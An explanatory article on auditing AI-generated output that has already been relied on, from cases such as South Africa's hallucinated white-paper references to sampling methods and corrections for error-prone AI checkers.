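# Re-checking AI output that is already in use

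## What a re-check of past AI output involves

When someone finds an error in a document, decision or program that an AI system produced, the rest of that system's work becomes suspect, including work that people have already relied on. A *look-back* is a re-check of that work prompted by such an error.

South Africa's Department of Home Affairs ordered a re-check in April 2026. The cabinet had recently approved its revised white paper on citizenship, immigration and refugee protection, and the reference list contained apparent AI "hallucinations", meaning plausible but false output from a language model. Briefly News reported that News24 had counted them in 102 of the 148 references. In its statement, *Home Affairs suspends two officials over use of AI "hallucinations"*, the department said it had also appointed a law firm to review all the policy documents it had produced since 30 November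 2022. It was not known how many of those documents, if any, had the same problem.

The start date is the day OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public, as TechCentral pointed out. The cut-off is crude because officials presumably wrote many later documents without AI, but the department seems to have had no list of the documents where they used it. It promised to add AI checks and declarations to its internal approvals only after the discovery, according to The Citizen's *Two Home Affairs officials suspended after AI 'hallucinations' found in policy paper*.

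The *backlog* is the output that may contain the error and has already been published, sent, merged into a codebase or acted on. Here, it is more than three years of policy documents. The *frame* is the list of items that the look-back can reach, which may not match the backlog. For example, if an official emailed a memo to another ministry and never filed it, the memo is in the backlog but not in the frame, so the look-back will miss any errors in it.

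The word "look-back" comes from medicine, where hospitals review the care of whole groups of patients. NSW Health's *Lookback* (2023), a binding policy for public hospitals in the Australian state of New South Wales, defines it as a process for notifying and tracking patients whom a clinical incident may have affected. The possible causes it lists include faulty IT systems, infections and blood products. The definition focuses on people more than on records, which is useful because working out which letters were wrong doesn't help the recipients until someone tells them.

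### How many are wrong, and which ones

Suppose an organisation has sent out 200,000 letters of advice, all drafted by an AI system, and one recipient shows that hers is wrong. Some of the letters are high-stakes, meaning that bad advice could seriously harm the recipient, and the rest are routine. A situation like this is plausible. Cohn (2026), in *IRS chatbot results may be wrong*, reported that incorrect answers from the US tax agency's chatbots could lead people to file incorrect tax returns.

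| Letters | Number sent | Number wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 20,000 | 2,000 | 10% |
| Routine | 180,000 | 4,000 | 2.22% |
| All | 200,000 | 6,000 | 3% |

The *error rate* is the share of items that contain at least one error under a stated standard, so a letter with four mistakes counts once. If the auditor samples the two groups separately, each is a *stratum*. She does not know the values in the last two columns, so her work is to learn about them or to act without them.

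She has to estimate how many letters are wrong and also find which ones they are, and solving one of these problems does not solve the other.

Suppose she draws 1,000 of the 200,000 letters at random and reads them with perfect accuracy. On average, about 100 will be high-stakes, with 10 wrong, and about 900 will be routine, with 20 wrong. If her sample matches these averages, its error rate is 3%, and she correctly estimates that 6,000 letters are faulty. But she has found only 30 of them and can't identify the other 5,970. If she read 10,000 letters instead, her estimate would be more precise and she would find about 300 faulty ones. To be sure of finding them all, she needs a *census*, a check of every item in the frame, and even that assumes she makes no mistakes.

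Searching without estimating has the opposite problem. If she searches for a sentence she knows is false and finds it in 500 letters, she can correct those 500, but she won't know whether they are all of the faulty letters or a twelfth of them.

Some very large studies only estimate the number of errors. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to match 111 million references in scientific papers to works that exist. A small share had always failed to match because of garbled formatting or gaps in the databases. The researchers used the failure rate from before language models were widely used as a baseline and counted only the excess above it, an estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025 across four collections of papers. They state explicitly that this estimate does not establish whether any individual reference is invented. Anyone who wanted to correct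 the papers would still have to check the unmatched references one at a time.

### The steps in order

A look-back needs a trigger, often a complaint from someone who knows the facts of the case. In February 2026 Canada's immigration department refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a biomedical researcher, saying that her job duties did not match the experience she claimed. *When AI gets it wrong* (Powell, 2026) reports that the duties listed in the refusal letter included wiring control circuits and building robot panels, which Adé had never done or claimed to have done. The letter disclosed the use of generative AI and stated that a human officer had verified the content. Her lawyer asked for reconsideration, and the department reopened the file. This would become a look-back if the department also examined the other refusals it had prepared in the same way.

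Not every trigger warrants a full review. The *Look-back Review Guideline Process Checklist* from Ireland's Health Service Executive sets out a short preliminary stage for deciding whether one is needed. A senior officer alerts an incident team within 24 hours, and the team meets within five working days. The team can use early audit data to make its decision.

The auditor next needs the *provenance record*, which shows which system, version and prompt produced an item, and who received it. If the false advice came from a prompt that was in use only in March, she can begin with March and check the other months more lightly. Without a record, she has to rely on dates and guesswork, as in South Africa.

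She draws up the frame from the record. Some organisations can rebuild a frame from outside sources, as the law firm Butler Snow could from court dockets when it re-checked its own filings. Re-checks normally begin with a narrow frame and widen it. When concerns arose in Northern Ireland about the urologist Aidan O'Brien, the first look-back covered only the 17 months to May 2020, although he had worked for the hospital trust since 1992. Part of its purpose was to establish how much further back to go. RQIA's *Review of Southern HSC Trust Urology Services and Lookback Review* (2023) gives the chronology. Starting with everyone can do harm, and NHS England's *National Patient Recall Framework* (2022) warns against including patients unnecessarily because a recall is stressful for people who turn out to be fine.

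The *review standard* is the written rule that defines what counts as an error. A *checker* is the person, program or other AI model that judges the items. NHS England wants reviewers to judge care by standard practice at the time of treatment. Checkers would similarly judge each letter by the rules in force on the day it went out, so a letter that was right in March would not become an error because the law changed in June. The recipient may still need to hear about the change, but that is a separate task. If the standard is vague, two checkers may interpret it differently and report different error rates for the same letters.

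Auditors usually estimate the number of faulty outputs before searching for them, because the estimate helps them decide how much searching is worthwhile. An auditor who expects 60 faulty letters will plan differently from one who expects 6,000.

In the search itself, a lot depends on how good the checker is, and three measures describe that:

- *Sensitivity* is the share of truly faulty items that the checker flags. Statisticians and computer scientists also call it recall, an unlucky word in a field where "recall" also means calling back patients or products.
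- *Specificity* is the share of sound items that the checker passes.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are truly faulty.

Down News' *Urology Lookback Review outcomes statement issued by Southern HSC Trust* reports that reviewers examined the records of 2,112 patients and identified 527 who needed an appointment, of whom 352 then had their care changed. If a change of care counts as a fault, precision was 67%. Sensitivity can't be calculated from the published totals because they don't show how many of the 1,585 patients who weren't called in also needed a change.

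The organisation can then correct the faulty items individually or apply a *blanket remedy*, which means correcting, withdrawing or compensating a whole group without checking each item. Home Affairs applied a small one when it withdrew the white paper's entire reference list, including the 46 entries outside News24's count. Little was lost, because the body of the text did not cite the references and the department believed someone had generated the list and attached it afterwards, according to Legalbrief's *Home Affairs to suspend officials over AI hallucinations*. Withdrawing 200,000 letters of advice to remove 6,000 bad ones would be much harder to defend, since it would unsettle 194,000 people whose advice was sound.

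Notifying the people who relied on an item is a separate step from correcting it, and is easy to do badly. If an organisation corrects its file copy of a letter but tells nobody, the recipient goes on following the old advice. NSW Health tells hospitals to contact patients individually where appropriate, to try to reach them all at about the same time and before the media does, and to use a script so that everyone hears the same thing. NHS England adds a database to track each patient's progress through the recall.

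Finally, someone has to check that the correction worked, including whether the new letters arrived and are right. If the same AI system drafted the corrections, there is no reason to trust them more than the originals. NSW Health has its experts recommend closing a look-back only once they find no current or ongoing risk to patients. Some steps can need repeating. The Southern Trust, for example, announced an extension of the urology review on the same day as its first results.

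### Testing, monitoring and looking back

When a system is tested before release, nobody has relied on its output yet. The testers choose the inputs, usually know the right answers, and can withhold the system if it performs badly. In live monitoring, staff or programs inspect output as the system produces it and may stop an error before the output is used. A look-back examines output that got through both. The inputs came from real use, the set of items is fixed, and some of the harm may already have happened.

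Good test scores are only weak evidence that past AI output is correct. *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval* (Sugue, 2026) describes a trial by the AI company Seekr of two older models on 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements. The models reached 95.0% and 92.5% accuracy when given only the correct statement, but accuracy fell when similar statements from other years were included. A tester who gave the models only the correct statement would have overestimated their accuracy in any office that keeps similar files together, as most do.

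Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose something like a routine look-back that doesn't wait for a trigger. They suggest that AI companies take random subsets of the code changes and analyses their systems produce and log what human review each one had, which defects were found, when, and how serious they were. They list this separately from pre-release evaluations and rate it the most laborious of the oversight measures they recommend to companies. Part of the difficulty is the review standard. They note that defects in code are fairly easy to define, but that reasonable people can disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific paper.

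### What is particular to AI output

Most of this would also apply to the work of a careless clerk or, as in Northern Ireland, a surgeon. AI output differs partly in volume. Chan and colleagues observe that automated researchers can produce more experiments, code and decisions needing review in a given time than people can. The same is true of letters. *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026) covers a survey in which more than six in ten financial services professionals said they believe an AI-generated error has reached client work. The survey measures beliefs rather than the number of errors, but it suggests that triggers for a re-check will not be rare.

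The errors also look plausible. A tired clerk's bad letter often has a visible flaw, such as a missing paragraph or the wrong name at the top, whereas an invented reference has an author, a year and a sensible title. Chan and colleagues suggest that existing quality checks may be better at catching human mistakes than AI ones. AI errors tend to be spread thinly across many documents. In preprints from arXiv, a repository for papers in mathematics, physics and computing, Zhao and colleagues found that the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only about 0.1 points. An auditor who checks only suspicious-looking items will therefore miss most of the faulty ones.

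The same fault can recur across everything that one version or prompt produced. If a system keeps last year's allowances next to this year's and sometimes reads from the wrong table, it may put the same false figure into thousands of letters. A clerk can make the same mistake, but it would harm fewer people because one clerk writes fewer letters. Repetition also makes the errors easier to find, because once the auditor understands one case, she may be able to find all the others by date, topic or wording. It is also the best argument for applying one remedy to the whole group, provided that the fault runs through all of it.

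A re-check depends on knowing which items AI produced, and often nobody knows. Chan and colleagues point out that much output is part human and part AI, and that organisations may have to build systems to track which is which. Programmers can trace some AI-written code through labels in a project's history, but letters and memos seldom carry similar labels. Official rules against AI tools are little help, because an organisation that forbids a tool has little reason to log where its staff used it. IRCC's briefing note *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* says that Canada's immigration department does not allow generative AI tools in support of decisions on applications, and the department told New Canadian Media much the same for *Canada says a human always decides your visa*. Yet Adé's refusal letter disclosed that generative AI was used in the review.

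The error may not show whether AI was used, either. In November 2026 Canada's Federal Court sent back a decision that had stripped a man of refugee status, partly because the tribunal had quoted a court ruling that does not exist. Mach (2026), in *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status*, reported that the judge called it "completely unclear" how the quotation arose. It looks like a chatbot's work, but the tribunal directs its members not to use AI in writing decisions, and even the man's own lawyer attributed the error to human carelessness. A re-check limited to AI-written decisions might have missed this one, and the man would still have lost his status.

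## How many items must be checked to estimate the error rate

An auditor who only wants to estimate the error rate can read a small part of the backlog, and the number of letters she needs to read depends very little on the backlog's size. The calculation is simplest if she catches every error and never marks a correct letter as wrong. Real checkers make mistakes. In *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026), three AI models judged the same 120 conversations for deception, and the share that passed ranged from 80% to 95%.

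### A simple random sample

In a simple random sample, every letter in the frame is equally likely to be selected. The auditor found that 30 of her 1,000 randomly selected letters were wrong, so she estimates an error rate of 3.0%. Another sample might have contained 24 wrong letters, or 37, so she also needs to know how far her estimate could be from the true rate.

The standard error measures the typical distance between such an estimate and the true rate. It is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of wrong letters in the sample and n is the number read. Here it is 0.54 percentage points. A 95% *confidence interval* is a range calculated from the standard error. If she repeated the procedure many times, about 95 in 100 of her ranges would contain the true rate.

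The textbook interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which gives 1.9% to 4.1%. It behaves badly when errors are rare. If she had found no wrong letters, it would run from 0% to 0%, as though she had proved the whole backlog sound. The statistician Edwin Wilson published a better one in 1927:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. With 30 wrong letters in 1,000, the Wilson interval is about 2.1% to 4.3%, or some 4,200 to 8,500 letters in the backlog. If 3% of what she reads is wrong, reading more narrows the range like this:

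| Letters read | Wrong letters found | 95% interval | Faulty letters in the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 1.0% to 8.5% | 2,100 to 16,900 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 2.1% to 4.3% | 4,200 to 8,500 |
| 4,000 | 120 | 2.5% to 3.6% | 5,000 to 7,200 |
| 10,000 | 300 | 2.7% to 3.4% | 5,400 to 6,700 |

Precision gets expensive quickly, because she has to read four times as many letters to halve the width of the range.

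The number of items to check usually depends very little on the size of the backlog. Veskoukis and Kalles (2025), in *Governance by Evidence*, checked 1,000 of 19,405 records of research papers that an AI model had sorted. They multiplied the standard error by a finite-population correction, √((N − n)/(N − 1)), where n is the number of items checked and N is the total number of items, and got a margin of error of at most 3.02 percentage points. Checking 1,000 items would give a margin of at most 3.09 points for a total of 200,000 and 3.10 for 20 million. The correction only becomes important when the auditor checks a large share of the total, such as 1,000 letters out of 2,000.

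Their worst case is an error rate of 50%, which is a sensible assumption for someone who knows nothing about the rate in advance. It can mislead an auditor who expects a low rate. At 3%, her margin would be only about one point, but that is a third of the rate she is trying to measure. The number of errors she finds matters more. If only 3 of the 1,000 letters she checked were wrong, the interval would run from 0.1% to 0.9%, or from about 200 to 1,800 faulty letters in total, which is too wide to be much use in planning a search.

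### When the sample contains no errors

Suppose she reads 300 letters and all of them are right. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. She can ask how high p could be before so clean a sample becomes implausible, which by convention means a chance below 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* sets out the calculation for side effects in small drug trials. For n letters she solves

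(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking logarithms gives a shortcut. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. *Missing data as data* credits this *rule of three* to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. With 300 clean letters the limit is 3/300, or 1%, so there could still be 2,000 faulty letters in the backlog even though she has found none.

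A spot check of 100 letters is even less reliable. At the true error rate of 3%, about one such check in 20 would turn up no errors, and the organisation might then announce that its letters were fine while 6,000 letters with errors were in circulation.

The rule also assumes that the items were read carefully. When a trial reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they studied and for how long. The rule of three accounts only for the number studied. Someone who skimmed 300 letters and found no errors may have missed some, so those letters can't be counted as 300 without errors.

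Sampling is a poor way to show that very few items are wrong. To be 95% sure that fewer than ten of the 200,000 letters are faulty, she would have to read about 52,000 without finding an error, and at that point reading all of them starts to look reasonable.

### Sampling the high-stakes letters separately

Only about 100 of the 1,000 letters in a simple random sample are high-stakes, and she may want more. In stratified sampling, she chooses how many letters to draw at random from each stratum and weights each stratum's results by its size.

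Jerzy Neyman worked out in 1934 how to divide a fixed number of checks so that the overall estimate is as precise as possible. The share of the checks that goes to each stratum should be proportional to N × S. Here N is the number of items in the stratum and S is their standard deviation, which for a right-or-wrong judgement is √(p(1 − p)). Strata get more checks if they are large or if their items vary a lot. In the example:

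- High-stakes: 20,000 × 0.300 = 6,000
- Routine: 180,000 × 0.147 ≈ 26,500

The high-stakes letters account for 6,000 of about 32,500, or 18.4%, so she reads 184 of them and 816 routine letters. She should find about 18 wrong letters in each group. Reporting 36 errors in 1,000 would overstate the error rate, because she deliberately read more high-stakes letters than their 10% share. Weighting the two groups' error rates by 10% and 90% gives an estimate of about 3.0%.

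The reward for all this is modest:

| How she divides 1,000 letters | High-stakes | Routine | Standard error, all letters | Standard error, high-stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 100 | about 900 | 0.54 points | 3.0 points |
| In proportion to size | 100 | 900 | 0.53 points | 3.0 points |
| Neyman allocation | 184 | 816 | 0.51 points | 2.2 points |
| Equal split | 500 | 500 | 0.61 points | 1.3 points |

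The overall standard error falls only from 0.54 to 0.51 points. The main gain is a more precise estimate for the letters that can do serious harm. Checking 184 of them lets her estimate that roughly 1,300 to 3,000 high-stakes letters are faulty, whereas checking 100 would give a range of 1,100 to 3,500. If she cares mainly about these letters, she might prefer the equal split and accept a less precise overall estimate.

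Experiments on AI output show the same small gain. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, simulated audits of one model's answers to a multiple-choice test, grouping the answers by the model's stated confidence. With 200 checks, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 2.46 points when they divided the checks in proportion to group size and 2.41 points under Neyman allocation. An equal split gave 4.56 points, because it put most of the checks in groups that contained few answers. The Neyman version also had an unfair advantage, because they calculated S from the full answer key, which no real auditor has.

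A bad guess at S can make the estimate less accurate. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared ways of estimating how often 19 question-answering systems gave answers that their cited evidence supported. Setting quotas from an automatic judge's scores cut the squared error by about half for one system and raised it by 72% for another. For the second system, the judge scored one group of answers with near certainty, so the formula reduced that group's quota from 25 checks to five, even though human readers had accepted only 77% of those answers. Proportional allocation is a safer default unless the auditor has good evidence about where the errors vary.

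### Letters that share a template

Letters written from the same template tend to be right or wrong together. The auditor may want to sample by template because she then has to look up the relevant rules only once for each. If she picks 20 templates at random and reads 50 letters from each, she reads 1,000 letters, but after the first few from each template, the rest add little information about the error rate.

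Statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of letters per template. The correlation ρ is 0 if two letters from one template are no more alike than any other two, and 1 if a template's letters are all right or all wrong. With m = 50 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, so her sample of 1,000 gives about as much information as 1,000 / 5.9 ≈ 170 independent letters. The 95% interval widens to between 1.3% and 6.8%, or 2,600 to 13,600 faulty letters.

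A correlation of 0.1 is mild. If one bad instruction spoils every letter from a template, ρ approaches 1 and her 1,000 letters are worth only about 20 independent ones. She can recover most of the loss by spreading the sample over more templates. Five letters from each of 200 templates have a design effect of only 1.4 at ρ = 0.1, so they are worth about 710 independent letters. A simple random sample from the whole frame avoids the problem, however the errors cluster. If she can read a few letters from every template, she can treat the templates as strata, and the similarity of letters within each template then makes her estimate more precise.

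### Passing or failing a batch

Sometimes an organisation has its letters in batches, perhaps one for each week, and only needs to decide which batches it can leave alone, rather than estimate an error rate. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed *acceptance sampling* for decisions like this at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s, when the company was buying telephone parts in very large lots.

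The auditor decides in advance how many letters to read from each batch and how many wrong ones to tolerate. For example, she might read 132 letters and pass the batch if no more than three are wrong. She then accepts a 4% risk of failing a good batch (with an error rate of 1%) and a 10% risk of passing a bad one (with an error rate of 5%).

Batches with error rates in between may pass or fail. One with a 3% error rate, the average in this backlog, passes 44% of the time. A batch that passes can still contain errors, since 5,000 letters with a 1% error rate include 50 wrong ones. In the Dodge and Romig scheme, inspectors checked every item in a failed lot and replaced the defective ones. Here that would mean checking every letter in each failed batch, so the organisation should work out how many batches are likely to fail before it commits to the scheme.

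### Stopping early

The auditor may not need to check all 132 letters. If two of the first nine are wrong, she already has good reason to think the batch is bad. Abraham Wald turned this idea into a precise method, *sequential sampling*, in 1943 while working on munitions testing at Columbia University.

She keeps a running score that compares two hypotheses, that the error rate is 5% and that it is 1%. A wrong letter is five times as likely at 5%, so it adds ln 5, or 1.61. A sound letter is slightly more likely at 1%, so it subtracts 0.04. She fails the batch if the score reaches 2.89 and passes it if the score falls to −2.25. These limits give about the same risks as the 132-letter plan. She can pass a batch after 55 sound letters in a row, and each wrong letter means reading about 40 more before she can pass it. On average she reads about 80 letters if the error rate is 1% and 60 if it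 is 5%.

Wald's test chooses between two rates. Estimating a rate is harder if she wants to be free to stop at any point. If she recalculates an ordinary 95% interval after every letter and stops when she likes the result, the interval will miss the true rate more than 5% of the time, because each recalculation is another chance to stop on a misleading result. A *confidence sequence* solves this with a series of intervals, one for each letter read. There is a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate, so she can stop after any letter. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea to Darling and Robbins in 1967.

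An auditor can build a 95% confidence interval for the error rate by testing each candidate rate with a series of imaginary bets. One gambler bets that the true rate is higher than the candidate, and another bets that it is lower. If the candidate is correct, the bets are fair, and each gambler has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever multiplying his stake by 40. If either gambler does so, the auditor discards the candidate. The true rate therefore has at most a 5% chance of being discarded, and the remaining rates form the interval.

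Lin and colleagues also predict which items are likely to be wrong, direct more checks to the groups they are unsure about, and correct for the unequal chances of selection. They replayed the method on 33,403 species labels from Kenyan wildlife monitoring that experts had already checked. It took a median of 603 checks to get within two percentage points of the true error rate, against 4,021 for an older confidence sequence and 4,154 for a conservative bound with a fixed sample size. The textbook approximation would have needed 1,481, and that assumes the auditor knows the true variance. Purely random selection with the same betting method took 814, so the choice of items accounted for only part of the saving. The mistakes clustered strongly by camera station, which made them easier to predict. Prediction would help less with letters whose errors were scattered evenly.

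### A pilot and then a second wave

To use Neyman's rule, an auditor needs to know the error rate in each stratum, which she is still trying to estimate. In a *two-wave audit*, she checks a small pilot sample first and uses the results to decide where to sample next.

Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, used this design to check a language model that had labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not. He recommends a pilot of 150 to 300 items covering every stratum, including items the model did not flag, followed by a second wave allocated among the strata by Neyman's rule. About 95% of the model's "remote" labels were right according to the text of the posting, but the model had missed 55% of the jobs that employers had marked as remote, which a check of the flagged items alone would not have shown.

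Neyman's rule fails when a pilot finds no errors in a stratum. The estimated spread is then zero, so the rule assigns no further checks to that stratum, even though the auditor may know very little about it. Farahat uses the rule of three in place of the zero.

The letters show why this is needed. A proportional pilot of 200 would include 20 high-stakes letters. If a tenth of the high-stakes group is faulty, all 20 would still have no faults about one time in eight. Neyman's rule would then assign all 800 remaining checks to the routine letters. Under the rule of three, 20 letters without a fault are still compatible with an error rate of 15%, and using that rate in the formula assigns about 170 of the 800 checks to the high-stakes group.

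The largest stratum in Farahat's audit held about 28,500 postings that the model had not flagged and that contained no obvious keyword for remote work. Before the second wave, he could say only that fewer than 3.3% of them were remote, so the model could have missed up to about 940 remote jobs. After he had read 336 of the postings without finding a remote job, the upper limit fell to 0.9%, or about 250 jobs.

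Pooling the checks from both waves and taking a simple average tends to make the error rate look too low. If the auditor happens to find few errors in a stratum during the pilot, she makes few further checks there, so the low estimate is barely corrected. If she happens to find many, she makes more checks, which pull the high estimate back toward the true rate. Liu and colleagues tested this with 250 checks per system, about a fifth of them in the pilot, and their nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 75% to 91% of the time. Quotas based on the pilot also gave less accurate estimates than quotas based on automatic scores alone, for all 19 systems. Averaging the two sets of quotas gave better estimates than the scores alone for 17 of the 19, but the intervals were still too narrow.

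This bias can be avoided. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026) describes an audit of passages from company filings in which researchers first read 200 passages, chosen to include many that a model had marked as positive. They then drew 800 at random from the other 26,079, within 150 groups, and recorded each passage's chance of selection. In the analysis, the first 200 represented only themselves, and the 800 represented the other 26,079. Liu and colleagues tested a similar way of combining samples and found that it removes the bias but uses the first sample inefficiently. Even with proportional quotas, the method's squared error was about 19% higher than that of a single sample of the same total size.

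A pilot would probably not be worth doing to estimate the overall error rate of the 200,000 letters, since even knowing the two rates exactly would make the estimate only 0.03 points more precise. It makes more sense when the auditor suspects that a few templates or dates account for most of the errors and doesn't know which.

### Why complaints cannot give a rate

All of these methods require the auditor to select letters at random, with probabilities she knows. Complaints don't meet this requirement because the recipients decide which letters to complain about.

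Suppose 100 people complain about 200,000 letters and 60 of them are right. Then 60% of the complaints are justified, and 0.03% of the letters led to a justified complaint, but neither figure is the error rate. The 60 justified complaints imply 6,000 faulty letters if one in a hundred recipients of a wrong letter notices and complains, but 600 if one in ten does, and the complaints can't be used to work out which is right. Some kinds of error will also be underrepresented, because people who are wrongly promised too much money have little reason to complain.

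Drug regulators have long had this problem with side effects that doctors and patients report voluntarily. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that official guidance advises against using such reports to estimate how common a side effect is. A lack of reports is just as hard to interpret. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city where nobody reports a burglary. If 99% of residents have answered the question, burglary must be rare, but if only 10% have, it could be common. An auditor who has received no complaints about 200,000 letters can't apply the rule of three to them, because nobody has checked all of them.

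The error rate among items found by a keyword search, or in the first batch an organisation reviews, may not match the overall rate. Michigan's unemployment agency, for instance, first reviewed fraud findings that its computer had made without any human involvement, so the error rate in that batch could not be applied to the rest.

The auditor can still save some work by treating the letters that drew complaints as a separate stratum. She reads all 100, counts the 60 errors as known, and draws a random sample from the other 199,900 to estimate how many more errors there are.

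## Correcting the estimate when the checker makes mistakes

The calculations so far assumed that whoever read the letters was always right. An auditor who has an AI model check all 200,000 of them can't assume that. Suppose her checker has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%:

| Letters | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 4,800 | 1,200 | 6,000 |
| Sound | 5,820 | 188,180 | 194,000 |
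| All | 10,620 | 189,380 | 200,000 |

The checker flags 5.31% of the letters, although only 3% are wrong. It rarely flags a sound letter, but sound letters outnumber wrong ones by 32 to 1, so even a few false alarms per hundred sound letters outnumber the errors it catches. Of the 10,620 letters it flags, 4,800 are wrong, a precision of 45%. It also passes 1,200 wrong letters.

The overcount depends on how many of the letters are wrong. If 13% were wrong, the checker's false alarms and misses would cancel out, and above 13% it would report too few errors. The auditor therefore can't correct every result by subtracting two percentage points.

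### Working back from flags to errors

The flagged share is made up of errors caught and false alarms:

flagged share = sensitivity × error rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − error rate)

Solving for the error rate gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

error rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

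For the letters, the corrected estimate is (0.0531 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0231 ÷ 0.77 = 3%. The numerator subtracts the share of letters the checker would flag if every letter were sound. Dividing by 0.77 is necessary because each extra percentage point of true errors raises the flagged share by only 0.77 points.

Statisticians call the denominator *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that flags correct letters as often as wrong ones. The correction divides by J, so it is impossible when J is 0 and unreliable when J is close to 0.

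### What happens if she misjudges the checker

The auditor gets exactly 3% only because she knows the sensitivity and specificity exactly. If she were slightly wrong about them, the same 10,620 flags would give quite different answers:

| Sensitivity she assumes | Specificity she assumes | Corrected error rate | Faulty letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 97% | 3.0% | 6,000 |
| 70% | 97% | 3.4% | 6,900 |
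| 90% | 97% | 2.7% | 5,300 |
| 80% | 98% | 4.2% | 8,500 |
| 80% | 96% | 1.7% | 3,400 |
| 80% | 94% | −0.9% | impossible |

When errors are rare, misjudging the checker's specificity by one percentage point typically distorts the estimate more than misjudging its sensitivity by ten. This is because nearly all the letters are correct, and specificity determines how many of those the checker wrongly flags.

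*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a health survey in East Africa, in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The correction lowered this rate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points, which is larger than the estimate. Most of that uncertainty came from the specificity, which was estimated in a study with only 32 HIV-negative people, one of whom tested positive. If one more had tested positive, the corrected rate would have been below zero. In *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) criticize the correction because it often gives negative rates and because its usual interval ignores the uncertainty in the test's estimated accuracy.

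Auditors of AI output are starting to use the correction too. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied it to GPT-5.4's judgments of whether the two items in each of 65,704 pairs, taken from reviews of scientific papers, were similar. On a calibration set of 164 pairs, the model's sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%, close to those of the checker in the example. But the specificity was estimated from three false alarms in 94 pairs, so the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. If the auditor calibrated her checker on so few sound letters, her estimate of the error rate could fall anywhere from zero to 5.3%.

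### When the checker is better at some letters than others

Sensitivity and specificity can differ between groups even if the overall figures are right. Suppose high-stakes letters are longer and more complicated, and the checker's specificity is 90% on those and 97.7% on routine ones. That still averages to 97%. If the auditor uses the 97% figure for both groups, she gets this:

| Letters | Flagged | Corrected estimate | Truly wrong |
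|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 3,400 | 3,640 | 2,000 |
| Routine | 7,220 | 2,360 | 4,000 |
| All | 10,620 | 6,000 | 6,000 |

The total is exactly right, but the estimates for both groups are badly wrong. She would conclude that most of the faulty letters are high-stakes, when two-thirds are routine.

Comparisons are especially vulnerable to this. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had AI judges mark two small language models' answers to biology questions. One model, Gemma 3, was truly 4.8 points more accurate than the other, Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction that used the same sensitivity and specificity for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that ruled out a tie. With another judge, the correction put Gemma 21.8 points behind. Both judges were much worse at marking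 Gemma's answers than Qwen's, so the shared correction made a wrong estimate worse. Calibrating each judge separately for each model removed the false confidence, but one of the resulting intervals ran from −64 to +53 points.

An auditor could easily make the same mistake when comparing two versions of a prompt to decide which to investigate. She needs to test the checker on letters from both versions.

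The correction also fails if the checker flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied the automatic quality gate of a chatbot that takes food and drink orders. The gate passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. The gate's AI judge had often detected such problems, but the developers had set the gate to respond only to crashes and a few fixed rules. A checker like this flags 0% of the items whether 3% or 30% are wrong, so no formula can recover the error rate.

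### Whether the correction is worth the reading

To learn how accurate the checker is, the auditor needs people to judge some of the letters. If they judge a random 1,000, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 0.75 points. If she ignores the checker and just counts the letters that people found to be wrong in the same 1,000, the standard error is 0.54 points.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out when the correction works better than direct counting for the same amount of human reading. They tried seven AI judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. None was accurate enough for the correction to work better there, though one was on an easier benchmark. AI checking has the greatest advantage when about half the items are wrong, which is not usual in a look-back.

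The correction is more attractive if somebody has already measured the checker's sensitivity and specificity. If the auditor knew both exactly, her standard error would be only 0.07 points. Lee and colleagues also show that the calibration letters can contain a much higher share of errors than the backlog, which would let her reuse an old test set. This only works if the checker has the same sensitivity and specificity on both sets of letters, and Fiedler's results are a reason to doubt that.

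### Prediction-powered inference

The 1,000 letters would be better used in the method that *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes. A cheap checker judges everything, and people judge a random sample to measure how far off the checker's count is.

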